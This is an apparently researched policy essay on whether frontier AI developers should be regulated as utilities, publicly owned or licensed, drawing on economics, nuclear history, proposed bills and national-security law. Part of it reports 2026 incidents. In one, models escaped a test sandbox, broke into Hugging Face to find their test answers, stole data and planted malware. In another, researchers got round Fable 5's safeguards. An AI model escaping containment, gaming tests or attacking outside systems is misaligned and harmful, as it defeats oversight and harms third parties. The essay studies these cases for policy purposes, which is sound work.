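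The chip layer is the most concentrated. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use to train models, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC prints them with machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can make. ASML comes closest to a textbook natural monopoly, since the technology took decades to develop and the world buys only a few dozen of the most advanced machines a year. Nvidia's position is less secure because Google designs its own AI chips and AMD and Intel are trying to catch up.

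Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have well over half of the world market in cloud computing, and few other companies can afford to build on that scale. This doesn't make the cloud a natural monopoly, because when demand is growing quickly, the industry needs a second company's data centre as well as the first. Newer companies such as CoreWeave have entered the market, and Anthropic now rents computing power from SpaceXAI, which develops a competing model.

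The evidence on models has changed a lot since 2023, when OpenAI had a clear lead. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra 2024), which revises the account they gave a year earlier, reports that by November 2024 there were 16 developers with models ranked above the original GPT-4 in a popular comparison by users. The best model would have beaten the fourth best only about 58% of the time. xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI had updated GPT-4 seven times in under 20 months, often just after a competitor took first place, and had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92%.

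Later evidence points the same way. Goldstein and Salib count four companies that could plausibly have claimed the world's best model at some point in the past two or three years: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. They also estimate that open-weight models are about six months behind the best. OpenAI's o3 model launched in 2025 at $10 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the more capable GPT-5 cost $1.25 later that year.

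Low prices are only weak evidence of healthy competition, because prices in a natural monopoly can be just as low until the losing firms give up. Korinek and Vipra cited observers who thought that developers' prices in 2024 barely covered the cost of answering queries. Even so, they saw economies of scale that could concentrate the market later. But all four of the leading developers from 2024 were still developing frontier models in late 2026, although xAI had become part of SpaceX.

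Applications are the easiest layer to enter, because a small company can rent a model and build a product on it in weeks. The danger comes from the layers below. In 2023, Microsoft and Google both added AI to their office software at the same price, $30 per user per month. OpenAI had also given a few partners early access to GPT-4. A company that depends on one model may find it hard to switch, and the model's developer can compete with it or cut off its access.

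Most customers aren't captive as long as four or five good models are on sale. AI may well become as essential as electricity, but this alone wouldn't make it a utility. Food is essential too, but it isn't treated as a utility because competing shops sell it. The argument for utility treatment requires both an essential service and a supplier that people can't avoid. At present, chips and the cloud fit that description better than models do.

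### Utility rules without public ownership

*The National Security Case for Public AI*, a September 2024 Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper by the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman and the former White House official Alex Pascal, proposes utility-style rules for the whole AI supply chain. The main rules are non-discrimination and the separation of businesses.

Non-discrimination would oblige chip makers, cloud companies and developers to serve all customers on equal terms. Google, for instance, could not keep its best chips for its own models while renting slower ones to Anthropic. Open Markets Institute's *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest* adds interoperability, which would make it easier to switch suppliers. Lockwood, in *A critique of the call for public AI*, asks whether antitrust law doesn't already cover all this. It covers some of it, but American courts rarely force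 a company to deal with its competitors. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* proposes amending the main antitrust statute as one way to ensure neutral access to computing.

A rule of equal treatment is harder to apply when supply is short. If ten developers want the same chips, somebody still has to choose between them by queue, auction or official decision. The rule would also need to let a developer refuse customers when it has good reason to think they might do harm.

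Separation would prevent one company from owning neighbouring layers. Sitaraman and Pascal compare it with the old American ban on railways owning the coal they carried. Without the ban, a railway with its own mine could charge other mines so much that they closed. Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure, calls the comparison imperfect because coal and railways were each useful to many markets, whereas a data centre is useless without chips. But that dependence strengthens the case for separation, because it gives the chip maker more power over the data centre.

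A law that split Google up by layer would remove a conflict of interest, but it might also weaken a competitor in chips, the layer with the fewest competitors. Google makes chips, rents out computing, trains models and sells applications. Its chips are among the few serious challenges to Nvidia, and it developed them largely because it had its own use for them.

Price rules suit AI least. Regulators can take months to approve a new electricity price, and a frontier model may be out of date by then. Goldstein and Salib think that having officials set both price and quality would be a disaster for such a fast-moving industry. Sitaraman and Pascal's counterexample of AT&T shows that regulated companies can innovate, since the American telephone monopoly funded Bell Labs' research from its regulated profits. But unlike AT&T, AI developers have competitors they could fall behind.

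Lockwood also objects that a water company can't leave its customers, while AI companies can move to countries with lighter rules. This does limit rules about where and how companies train models. It matters less for rules about sales, since a government can apply them to anyone who sells in its market, and few developers would give up American customers.

### Public ownership of the concentrated layer

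If the bottleneck is in chips or the cloud, nationalising a developer would not remove it. A state-owned Anthropic would still need Nvidia's designs, TSMC's factories and a cloud provider's data centres.

Washington can't take control of most of the chip layer. It can't nationalise a Dutch or Taiwanese company, and if it bought Nvidia, it would own the designs but still depend on TSMC to make the chips. Its stake in Intel is a bet on a second manufacturer, and supporting one may do more for competition than buying the existing leader.

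Data centres are easier to buy, and *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* lists nationalising the supply of computing as a last resort if neutrality rules fail. A cloud company like Google can favour its own models in ways that are hard for a regulator to see, such as faster repairs or earlier access to new chips. A public owner would have the same conflict of interest only if it trained models too. But the state would have to replace the chips every few years at great expense, and elected politicians would come under pressure over who got to use them.

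### A public option for AI

Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Regulation*, describe several forms of public option, including a public chatbot, a national AI agency similar to a health service, and library-like bodies that help people use a variety of models. They think that officials who have built AI will regulate it better. They mainly warn that a public model risks irrelevance if it can't compete with private ones.

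Sitaraman and Pascal want the US government to build data centres, organise public data, train models and hire the people to do it. The government would then have an alternative if a contractor overcharged or refused to serve it. Their example is Elon Musk, whose control of the Starlink satellite network let him limit Ukraine's use of it during the war. A public developer could also work on problems with little commercial reward, such as administering veterans' benefits.

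They consider existing American programmes too small and too dependent on private companies. The National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power, relied on contributions from the dominant AI firms in its pilot phase. The Department of Energy had asked for $455 million for a larger programme, which also seemed likely to use some private infrastructure.

Lockwood thinks hiring is the biggest obstacle. Sitaraman and Pascal hope that staff who believe in the mission will be "more affordable", but Lockwood replies that no such AI experts will work for government salaries. Higher pay wouldn't be enough either, because the best people also want a clear purpose and a supportive workplace. Goldstein and Salib have a similar doubt, since private developers are already competing for the same few researchers.

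Lockwood's other main criticism is that the plan overlooks what already works. Contractors run the Oak Ridge and Los Alamos national laboratories for the government, and companies such as IBM and HPE have built their supercomputers. Much of the software for training AI is open source, so the government can use it and help improve it. On this view, the government can do useful public work without owning every layer. That seems right for scientific research, but it doesn't answer the worry about dependence, because a contractor that builds the only suitable machine can still stop working with the government.

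Switzerland has gone further than the United States by building a fully public model. In September 2025 two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model whose larger version has 70 billion parameters. They published the training code, documented the data, and honoured websites' opt-outs from AI training. Apertus covers more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh. It performed roughly as well as a Meta model of the same size from the previous year, which put it well behind the best private systems.

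An earlier public effort came closer to the frontier. Vipra and Korinek noted in 2023 that Falcon, from a research institute of the Abu Dhabi government, beat Meta's first LLaMA model on some tests. Private developers soon overtook it. A government can evidently train a respectable model, but it has to keep paying for new ones to stay competitive, and neither project shows that a public body can do this at the frontier.

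A public model six months or a year behind would be much cheaper, for the same reason that private followers can catch up so quickly. But people can already download good models of that age for free, so a public version would have to offer something those lack, such as a documented source for its training data, good coverage of a small language, or a promise that service will continue if a foreign developer withdraws. A school or a tax office may find that worth paying for. Even so, the public model would do little to lower the price of the best models, because the customers who pay most for them can't wait.

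## Do the dangers of frontier AI call for control of every developer?

Competition protects a developer's customers, because they can switch to another model, but it doesn't protect people who aren't customers. If criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients harmed may never have dealt with the developer. Their injuries are an externality, and governments usually deal with externalities by controlling the activity that causes them, as they do with factories that pollute rivers.

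### Why a developer may take too much risk

A company that must pay for all the damage it does has a good reason to prevent it, but only if it can afford to pay. Economists call a company "judgment-proof" when it could do far more damage than it could ever pay for. Such a company has little reason to worry about damage beyond what it can pay.

A large enough disaster would put any developer in that position. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion when its shares began trading. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing harm on that scale, perhaps by helping someone make a virus. The expected harm is $160 billion, but shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is only $13 billion. A $50 billion precaution that removed the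 danger would be worth the money for the public but not for the shareholders. Insurance wouldn't help much, because no insurer has $16 trillion.

Competition makes this worse. Two developers might each be able to spend another six months testing a model. If both wait, neither loses customers to the other, but if only one waits, it may lose half its business. Each is therefore tempted to release early, although both would prefer that both wait. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models such a race mathematically. It finds that extra competitors can increase the danger, especially when winning depends more on cutting corners than on skill. More surprisingly, the danger in the model also grows when the teams know more about each other's progress.

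Competition doesn't always make companies neglect safety. Airlines compete fiercely and are very safe. But a crash kills an airline's own customers, everyone knows whose plane it was, and a regulator can ground the fleet. The race argument is more convincing for harms that fall on outsiders and are hard to trace.

Some of the developers' leaders seem to see the problem similarly. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI among those who want more government oversight. Each may be willing to slow down if the others have to, or they may expect the rules to keep out new competitors.

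A voluntary promise doesn't solve the problem, because a company that keeps its promise may lose customers to one that doesn't. In September 2026 those three, with the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed an accord with President Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. The accord is voluntary, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

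### One dangerous developer or five?

Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance a year of causing a disaster, and the chances are independent, so that a failure at one makes a failure at another no more likely. The chance that all five get through the year safely is 0.98 multiplied by itself five times, which is 90.4%. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore 9.6%. In general, for n developers with chances p1, p2 and so on:

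P(at least one disaster) = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − pn)

If the government made one of the five developers perfectly safe, the total risk would fall from 9.6% to 7.8%. A rule that halved the risk at every developer would lower it to 4.9%, so fairly good control of all five would achieve much more than perfect control of one. Buying a company would lower the total to 7.8% only if the state closed it or ran it perfectly safely. If the company carried on as before under public ownership, the total wouldn't change.

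The answer changes when one developer is far more dangerous than the rest. If one developer poses a 10% risk and four others pose 0.5% each, the total risk is 11.8%. Removing the dangerous developer reduces the total to 2.0%, while halving every developer's risk reduces it to 5.9%. In this case the government should concentrate on that one company, although it could suspend the company's work without buying it.

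Risks may also be correlated, for instance if all five developers use the same faulty software. In the extreme case, the only danger is a shared fault with a 2% yearly chance of causing a disaster at all five at once. Removing one developer then does not reduce the chance of a disaster. Failures still average one every ten years, as they did when the risks were independent, but they come five at a time.

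| Assumption | Yearly chance of disaster | After removing the first developer's risk | After halving every risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five developers at 2%, independent | 9.6% | 7.8% | 4.9% |
| One at 10%, four at 0.5%, independent | 11.8% | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| One shared fault at 2% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. The Associated Press reports that Amodei put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. That is a guess about AI as a whole, so even if it is right, it doesn't show whether one developer is much more dangerous than another. To have good grounds for singling one out, a government would need comparable information about all of them, which it could get only by inspecting every developer or at least making them all report.

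### The hacking incidents of 2026

Some evidence about the causes of accidents comes from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests of how well the models could hack. Developers normally run such tests in a sandbox, a closed computing environment without internet access.

BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models got out by themselves, exploiting a vulnerability that the company hadn't known about. They then worked out that the answers to their test were probably on Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and software, and broke into it. According to a September press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, over 1,000 AI agents were involved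 and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

Anthropic's sandbox was connected to the internet by mistake, so its models didn't have to escape. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with the outside company that had set up the sandbox. In one of three incidents, a model attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target and took several hundred rows of data. In another, a model uploaded malware to a public registry of Python software, and the malware stole credentials from a security company that downloaded it. The earliest incident was in April, but Anthropic found out only when OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search its records.

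Meta's incident had the same cause as Anthropic's. Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, identify the outside company as Irregular, which tests models' hacking abilities for several developers. Irregular told them that the fault was the same one Anthropic had disclosed the week before. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that Irregular would not say whether other clients were affected. Martin also links Irregular to OpenAI's incident, but Pardesi and Dey give that incident a separate cause, which fits OpenAI's own account better.

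The Anthropic and Meta cases are a small example of correlated risk. One contractor's mistake exposed both companies, even though they have different owners and Anthropic has its unusual trust. A state-owned developer could easily have hired the same contractor. A rule on isolating dangerous tests would cover every developer that runs them, and could cover contractors too.

OpenAI's failure looks more specific to the company, because its sandbox had a hole, its models tried to cheat, and its staff were slow to notice. An inspector might reasonably require more of OpenAI than of a developer with better monitoring. But all three companies had models that could break into real systems once they were online, and any rival with an equally capable model would face the same danger if its sandbox failed.

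Ranking developers by the number of incidents they have disclosed would be a mistake, because a company that searches its records carefully will find more. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents, but that total means little unless we know how serious each one was. The known damage from the summer's break-ins was far below the scale of a pandemic. The break-ins are good evidence that developers can lose control of a test, but we can't infer much from them about how often this would end in disaster.

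### What happened with atomic energy

American politicians have already had to decide whether private companies could be trusted with a technology that might kill millions of people. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the federal government the only lawful owner of fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) and of nearly all the plants that produced it. Anyone who already owned fissile material had to hand it over for compensation. A new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the wartime bomb project from the army.

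This was a monopoly over a material, and the government created it without nationalising any company. General Electric ran the plutonium plant at Hanford under contract, and its shareholders kept their shares. The reason for the monopoly applied to the whole industry because plutonium is equally dangerous whichever company has it.

The monopoly didn't last long in its original form. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain followed in 1952, so there was less to gain from secrecy. American companies also wanted to build power stations, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let them own and run reactors under a licence from the Commission. The Commission both promoted and policed the industry until Congress voted in 1974 to split the Commission up. The government kept the weapons, and until 1964 it also owned the reactor fuel and leased it to the operators.

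The operators of these reactors were judgment-proof too. Insurers would cover only $60 million of damage per reactor, far less than a serious accident could cost. In 1957 Congress promised up to $500 million more in public money and capped the companies' liability at the combined $560 million. This made private nuclear power possible, but it also spared the companies some of the cost of an accident. A government that licenses AI developers would have to decide who pays for damage beyond what the developers can afford.

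The comparison with AI fails in several ways. A government can weigh its plutonium and notice if some is missing, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place and can make as many more copies as he likes. Soviet spies stole the design of the atomic bomb from a government project, so state ownership alone wouldn't prevent such theft. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reported that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND. A company at that level could probably stop a criminal gang or a dishonest employee.

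Chips are a closer match for fissile material because they are physical objects that few companies can make. Belfield points out that the sensitive goods controlled by nuclear exporters have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. This makes it practical to watch who is collecting enough chips to train a frontier model. But computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. Belfield describes 10^26 calculations in training as a common threshold for extra scrutiny. If the computation needed to train an equally capable model falls as fast as Epoch AI estimates, a developer could match a model at that threshold two years later while staying well below it. Belfield expects governments to raise the threshold over time so that it covers only the few largest models. Older models would then escape the extra scrutiny even though they were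 no less dangerous than before.

In 1946 no household got its electricity from a reactor, so a state monopoly took nothing away from ordinary people. Millions of people already use frontier AI for ordinary work, so a government that copied the 1946 Act today would take over a service they rely on and would soon have to decide what to let them do with it. The 1954 licensing system is therefore the better precedent for most AI models, though the earlier monopoly might suit a model that was useful mainly as a weapon.

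### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the full proposal on 23 September. Under their bill, the government would control the whole industry without buying any of it. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a model, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

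The penalties would partly address the problem of companies that can't pay. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which an executive would fear even if the company was bankrupt. A company could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal order to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. The law would apply to everyone, and the government would single out a company only for breaking it.

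The bill's weakest part is its definition of what it bans. In the sponsors' early summary, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the definition includes any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some models already on sale arguably do that. Roll Call reports that the bill also bans warning signs of superintelligence, including the ability to deceive humans. Good chatbots can already write convincing lies. Casar says he doesn't want to pause all AI, so the new department would have to use a much narrower definition.

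Employees of several leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, but it had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. Sanders intends to revive it when Democrats take over in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Many other proposals in Congress are milder, including independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" that would let a company stop its own systems.

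### Ackerman's call for nationalisation

The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants the state to take over the AI companies. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and quotes an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, who thinks AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. Ackerman attacks a bill that Anthropic supports, under which regulators could block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing $1 billion of damage. He describes this as permission to harm up to 50 people. That seems unfair, because a threshold for blocking a model doesn't make smaller harms lawful.

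Many readers took him to be proposing a bailout. Three days later, Ackerman (2026) replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing. He suggested using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, an earlier essay in his newsletter, Forever Wars, acknowledged that this law might not allow outright nationalisation.

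Ackerman gives several reasons that support different remedies. The danger of extinction would be the same if more trustworthy people owned the companies, so it is a reason to control the whole industry. His complaint that Altman's board once dismissed him for a lack of candour is about one company, and appointing a new chief executive could resolve it. His claim that the question is one of sovereignty and that "the people must win" is about who should hold power, and it would apply even if AI were fairly safe. Only this last reason clearly requires taking the companies away from their owners. If AI is as dangerous as Hubinger fears, a government that had seized the developers would still have to stop them from building it.

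### A single project

Belfield proposes that the United States, its allies and the companies form a partnership to carry out frontier training at a few very secure sites. This would fall between licensing and nationalisation. The partnership would start as a pilot, grow if that went well, and eventually absorb the remaining projects. The United States and its allies would later seek agreements with their adversaries. Belfield thinks one joint project would be safer and more legitimate than separate efforts by big companies or single countries. He also expects frontier training to become too expensive for almost anyone else.

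Similarly, Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes Altman as saying that it "might be better" if artificial general intelligence were a government project, although he thought this unlikely to happen soon.

On the earlier figures, replacing five independent developers, each with a 2% yearly chance of causing a disaster, with one project at the same risk cuts the overall yearly chance from 9.6% to 2%. The single project would be safer than the five developers as long as its own risk was below 9.6%. It would also end the race between the companies that joined it. These are serious advantages, but this comparison leaves out how other countries would react and the danger of giving one organisation so much power.

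Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, try to include both. They compare four futures: a national project in which the US races for dominance, today's light regulation, a stand-off in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI, and an international halt. They rate each one on four kinds of risk, including "lock-in", which means a lasting bad outcome such as a worldwide dictatorship.

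| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threats of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. But their view of a national project doesn't depend entirely on that belief. They think a national project would make misuse less likely than light regulation would, but make war and lock-in more likely. Someone who dismissed the danger of losing control of AI would still have to weigh the lower risk of misuse against the higher risks of war and lock-in. Belfield's project might carry less risk of war because it would include allies and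 aim for agreements with rivals, although China might not see much difference between the two projects.

### Does danger justify ownership?

Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposes both government ownership and government control. He observes that every major technological revolution leads to calls for central management or state ownership in the name of safety, jobs or sharing wealth. That history is a good reason to ask for evidence of danger, but it can't settle whether AI needs such control, because some of those calls were right. Few people today, for example, would want private companies to trade freely in plutonium.

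The danger comes from training, testing and releasing models. Belfield's scheme for regulation inside each country shows how a state could control those activities without owning the developers. Developers would give notice of a large training run and submit a risk assessment. In time they might need permission to begin, as they would for a rocket launch or a hazardous biological experiment. A developer that refused to comply would not be allowed to acquire the chips it needed. The rules would cover a new company as soon as it planned a large enough run, whereas a government that relied on ownership would have to keep buying new companies as they appeared.

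One advantage of public ownership is that a state should, in theory, take more care than a company, because it can raise taxes to pay for more damage and its own citizens are among the likely victims. But the record is mixed. Sanders warns of an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, but the Soviet state owned that power station, designed its reactor and employed its inspectors. Officials there had targets to meet and a reason to hide faults. A government racing another to superintelligence could face similar pressure.

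The dangers of frontier AI alone support strict control of its development, up to a ban on the most dangerous kinds. They support public ownership only if control keeps failing, for example because inspectors can't understand what a developer is doing without running the company themselves, or if it is only safe to have one project.

### Foreign developers and open-weight models

A national government can't control every developer by either method. If two of the five developers in the example are abroad and beyond its reach, halving the risk at the other three lowers the total risk from 9.6% to 6.8%. Buying and closing all three would still leave a 4.0% risk from the two foreign developers, which might also hire the researchers who lost their jobs.

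TechRadar makes the common objection that a purely American ban might simply help competitors elsewhere. Casar says that people in the industry have raised it too. The objection's strength depends on the danger. Who is ahead may matter a great deal if the worry is that an enemy will use AI as a weapon. But if nobody can control a superintelligent system, winning the race to build one is no protection, and an American pause would at least remove some competitors. It might also slow the others, which learn from American models.

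Regulation can reach further abroad than public ownership can. The US government can't buy DeepSeek, but it can set conditions for selling models in the United States and restrict chip exports. Belfield would go further, with an international agreement that let countries import advanced chips only if inspectors had certified their regulation of frontier AI. The Sanders–Casar bill also calls for export controls and a treaty.

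Open-weight models are harder for any government to control, because it must act before their release; it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, takes account of this by counting the release of an open-source system as deployment, just like selling access to a closed one, according to the copy on congress.wiki. By contrast, Pardesi and Dey report that the Trump administration told developers that open-weight models would be exempt from its voluntary safety tests.

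Holding back powerful models also hinders defenders. Hugging Face tried to use Claude to analyse an attack by OpenAI's agents, but Claude's safeguards blocked the request. The company then used a model from Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. If a licensing system made American models safer by having them refuse such work, it could leave defenders dependent on foreign models, unless it gave hospitals, banks and security teams a quick way to prove who they were.

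Even so, a delay has some value. In the about six months before open-weight models catch up, a software company with early access to a closed model could find and fix vulnerabilities that anyone could later exploit with an open one.

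## Does national security justify control of one company or of all?

A few months' head start matters even more to a government that expects an enemy to use the same models. Frontier AI could help one country break into another's computer networks, plan a military campaign or design weapons. Officials who want control of it for these reasons cite national security, but the phrase covers at least four claims, which apply to different companies.

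| Claim | Developers it covers |
|---|---|
| The armed forces must be able to count on the AI they use | Whichever supplier they depend on |
| Foreign spies must not steal model weights | Every developer whose weights are worth stealing |
| The state must be able to stop a dangerous release | Every developer with a model above some level of capability |
| The country must build the most powerful AI before a rival does | Possibly all of them, merged into one national project |

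Someone can accept some of these four arguments without accepting them all. For example, a senator who worries only about theft has no reason to care which model the army buys, and one who wants to stop dangerous releases may not care whether America or China is ahead.

### Military access and the Defense Production Act

Suppose the US Air Force plans its supply flights with Claude and has to wait because Anthropic's computers are busy with commercial customers. The Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that Ackerman hoped to use for confiscation, lets the president give defence work priority while the company stays privately owned.

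He does this mainly through priority orders. Officials attach a rating to a contract, and the supplier must fill that contract before any unrated order. The higher of the two ratings, DX, is for the most urgent programmes. The government still pays for what it buys, and the Act protects the supplier from liability to customers whose deliveries come late as a result.

The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, for instance by reserving some of a cloud company's chips for defence. But the Act lets him control the ordinary civilian market for a material only if he first finds that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without badly disrupting civilian supply.

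Officials can demand information from companies too, and President Biden used this power for AI in October 2023. His executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 calculations, the results of their safety tests and how they protected their model weights. This applied to any developer above that threshold, whether or not it worked for the military. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department finished the detailed rules. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy who wrote The Cairo Review's essay on nationalising AI labs, thinks the order still mattered because it made special government access to information about frontier models seem normal.

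The Act is less useful for changing what a company makes. Early in 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over the company's ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon had placed a priority order for a Claude without those limits, Anthropic could have cited two exceptions in the Commerce Department's regulations, which let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms of sale. The government could have replied that it was only asking for another version, since developers already supply the same model with different safeguards to different customers. The law could support either side. Even if the government won, it would need unwilling engineers to retrain the model, and they could resign.

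The original Act allowed the president to take a company's property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953.

The need for military access depends on who supplies the armed forces, and has little to do with how powerful a model is. If the air force relied on a modest model from a small developer, the government would need to bind that developer, but could leave alone a far more capable competitor with no defence work. Triolo describes reports that the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, was using an advanced Anthropic model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. He expects the government to demand guaranteed access, and the right to override a developer's objections, if such work becomes central to its operations.

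### Protecting model weights from theft

If three American developers have equally good models, a foreign intelligence service needs to steal only one, and will presumably target the developer with the weakest security. The government could buy one of the three and guard it like a missile base, but the spies would try the other two. Making one developer safe removes its share of the risk of an accident but may do nothing to prevent theft, so a minimum security standard has to cover all three.

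The state can offer companies security help that they lack, and it doesn't need to own shares in them to do so. It can warn them of planned attacks, check the backgrounds of key staff, and test their defences using people whose job is to break into foreign networks.

A security rule could also expire as a model ages. If open-weight models are about six months behind the best, a thief would soon gain little from having stolen a model, because anyone could download one about as good. A developer that publishes its weights needs to guard them only until publication.

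Physical security doesn't stop every leak. In distillation, a competitor sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has often accused foreign developers, including DeepSeek, of doing this. A competitor can do it as an ordinary customer, so the remedy is to watch for suspicious patterns of use. Research methods are even harder to protect, because an employee can take a good idea to another company.

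### The order against Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government took two Anthropic models off the market, which made the question of authority over releases much more practical. Anthropic had released both on 9 June, using the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong protections against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer protections and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive work.

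The concern came from Amazon, Anthropic's investor and supplier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein presents both this account and Anthropic's, which is that the finding was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known.

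At 5.21 p.m. on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

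On 26 June the department let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after the models had been offline for 18 days. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards for future models. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests.

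The department acted under export control law, which had previously affected AI mainly through restrictions on chips. It used an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Harvard Law Review, the department cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, although its order covered foreigners from all countries. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

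It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. A customer in Paris sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access within them, presumably because it thought the bill was necessary. Rozenshtein finds the government's authority plausible because some answers, such as instructions for a cyberweapon, could themselves be controlled information. Harvard Law Review replies that the order restricted the models as a whole, not answers of that kind.

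Nationality was a poor guide to who was dangerous. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using Fable, while a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could not have helped fix it. Rozenshtein warns that lasting controls of this kind would make it very hard for American developers to recruit the foreign researchers they depend on.

### Would the order have covered a rival's model?

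Controlling one company would not be enough to protect national security. The export control order applied only to two named Anthropic models, and OpenAI could have released an identical model the same evening. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether the worrying capability was unique to one developer and whether officials had tested every model against the same standard.

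Anthropic's own tests suggest that Fable 5 was not unique. Every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but another laboratory that had Amazon's report could repeat the test. If the result is right, a rule against any model that can do what Fable did would cover much of the industry. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) warned that such a standard would stop essentially all new frontier model releases.

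The government may have had a better reason than this comparison suggests. Fable's safeguards restricted access to a model that Anthropic itself considered unusually good at hacking. A small gap in them might have led to a larger one, and getting around them would have exposed more than getting around a weaker model's safeguards. If that was the worry, the order applied to one company because only one had released a model that strong, and the same reason would apply to any rival that caught up.

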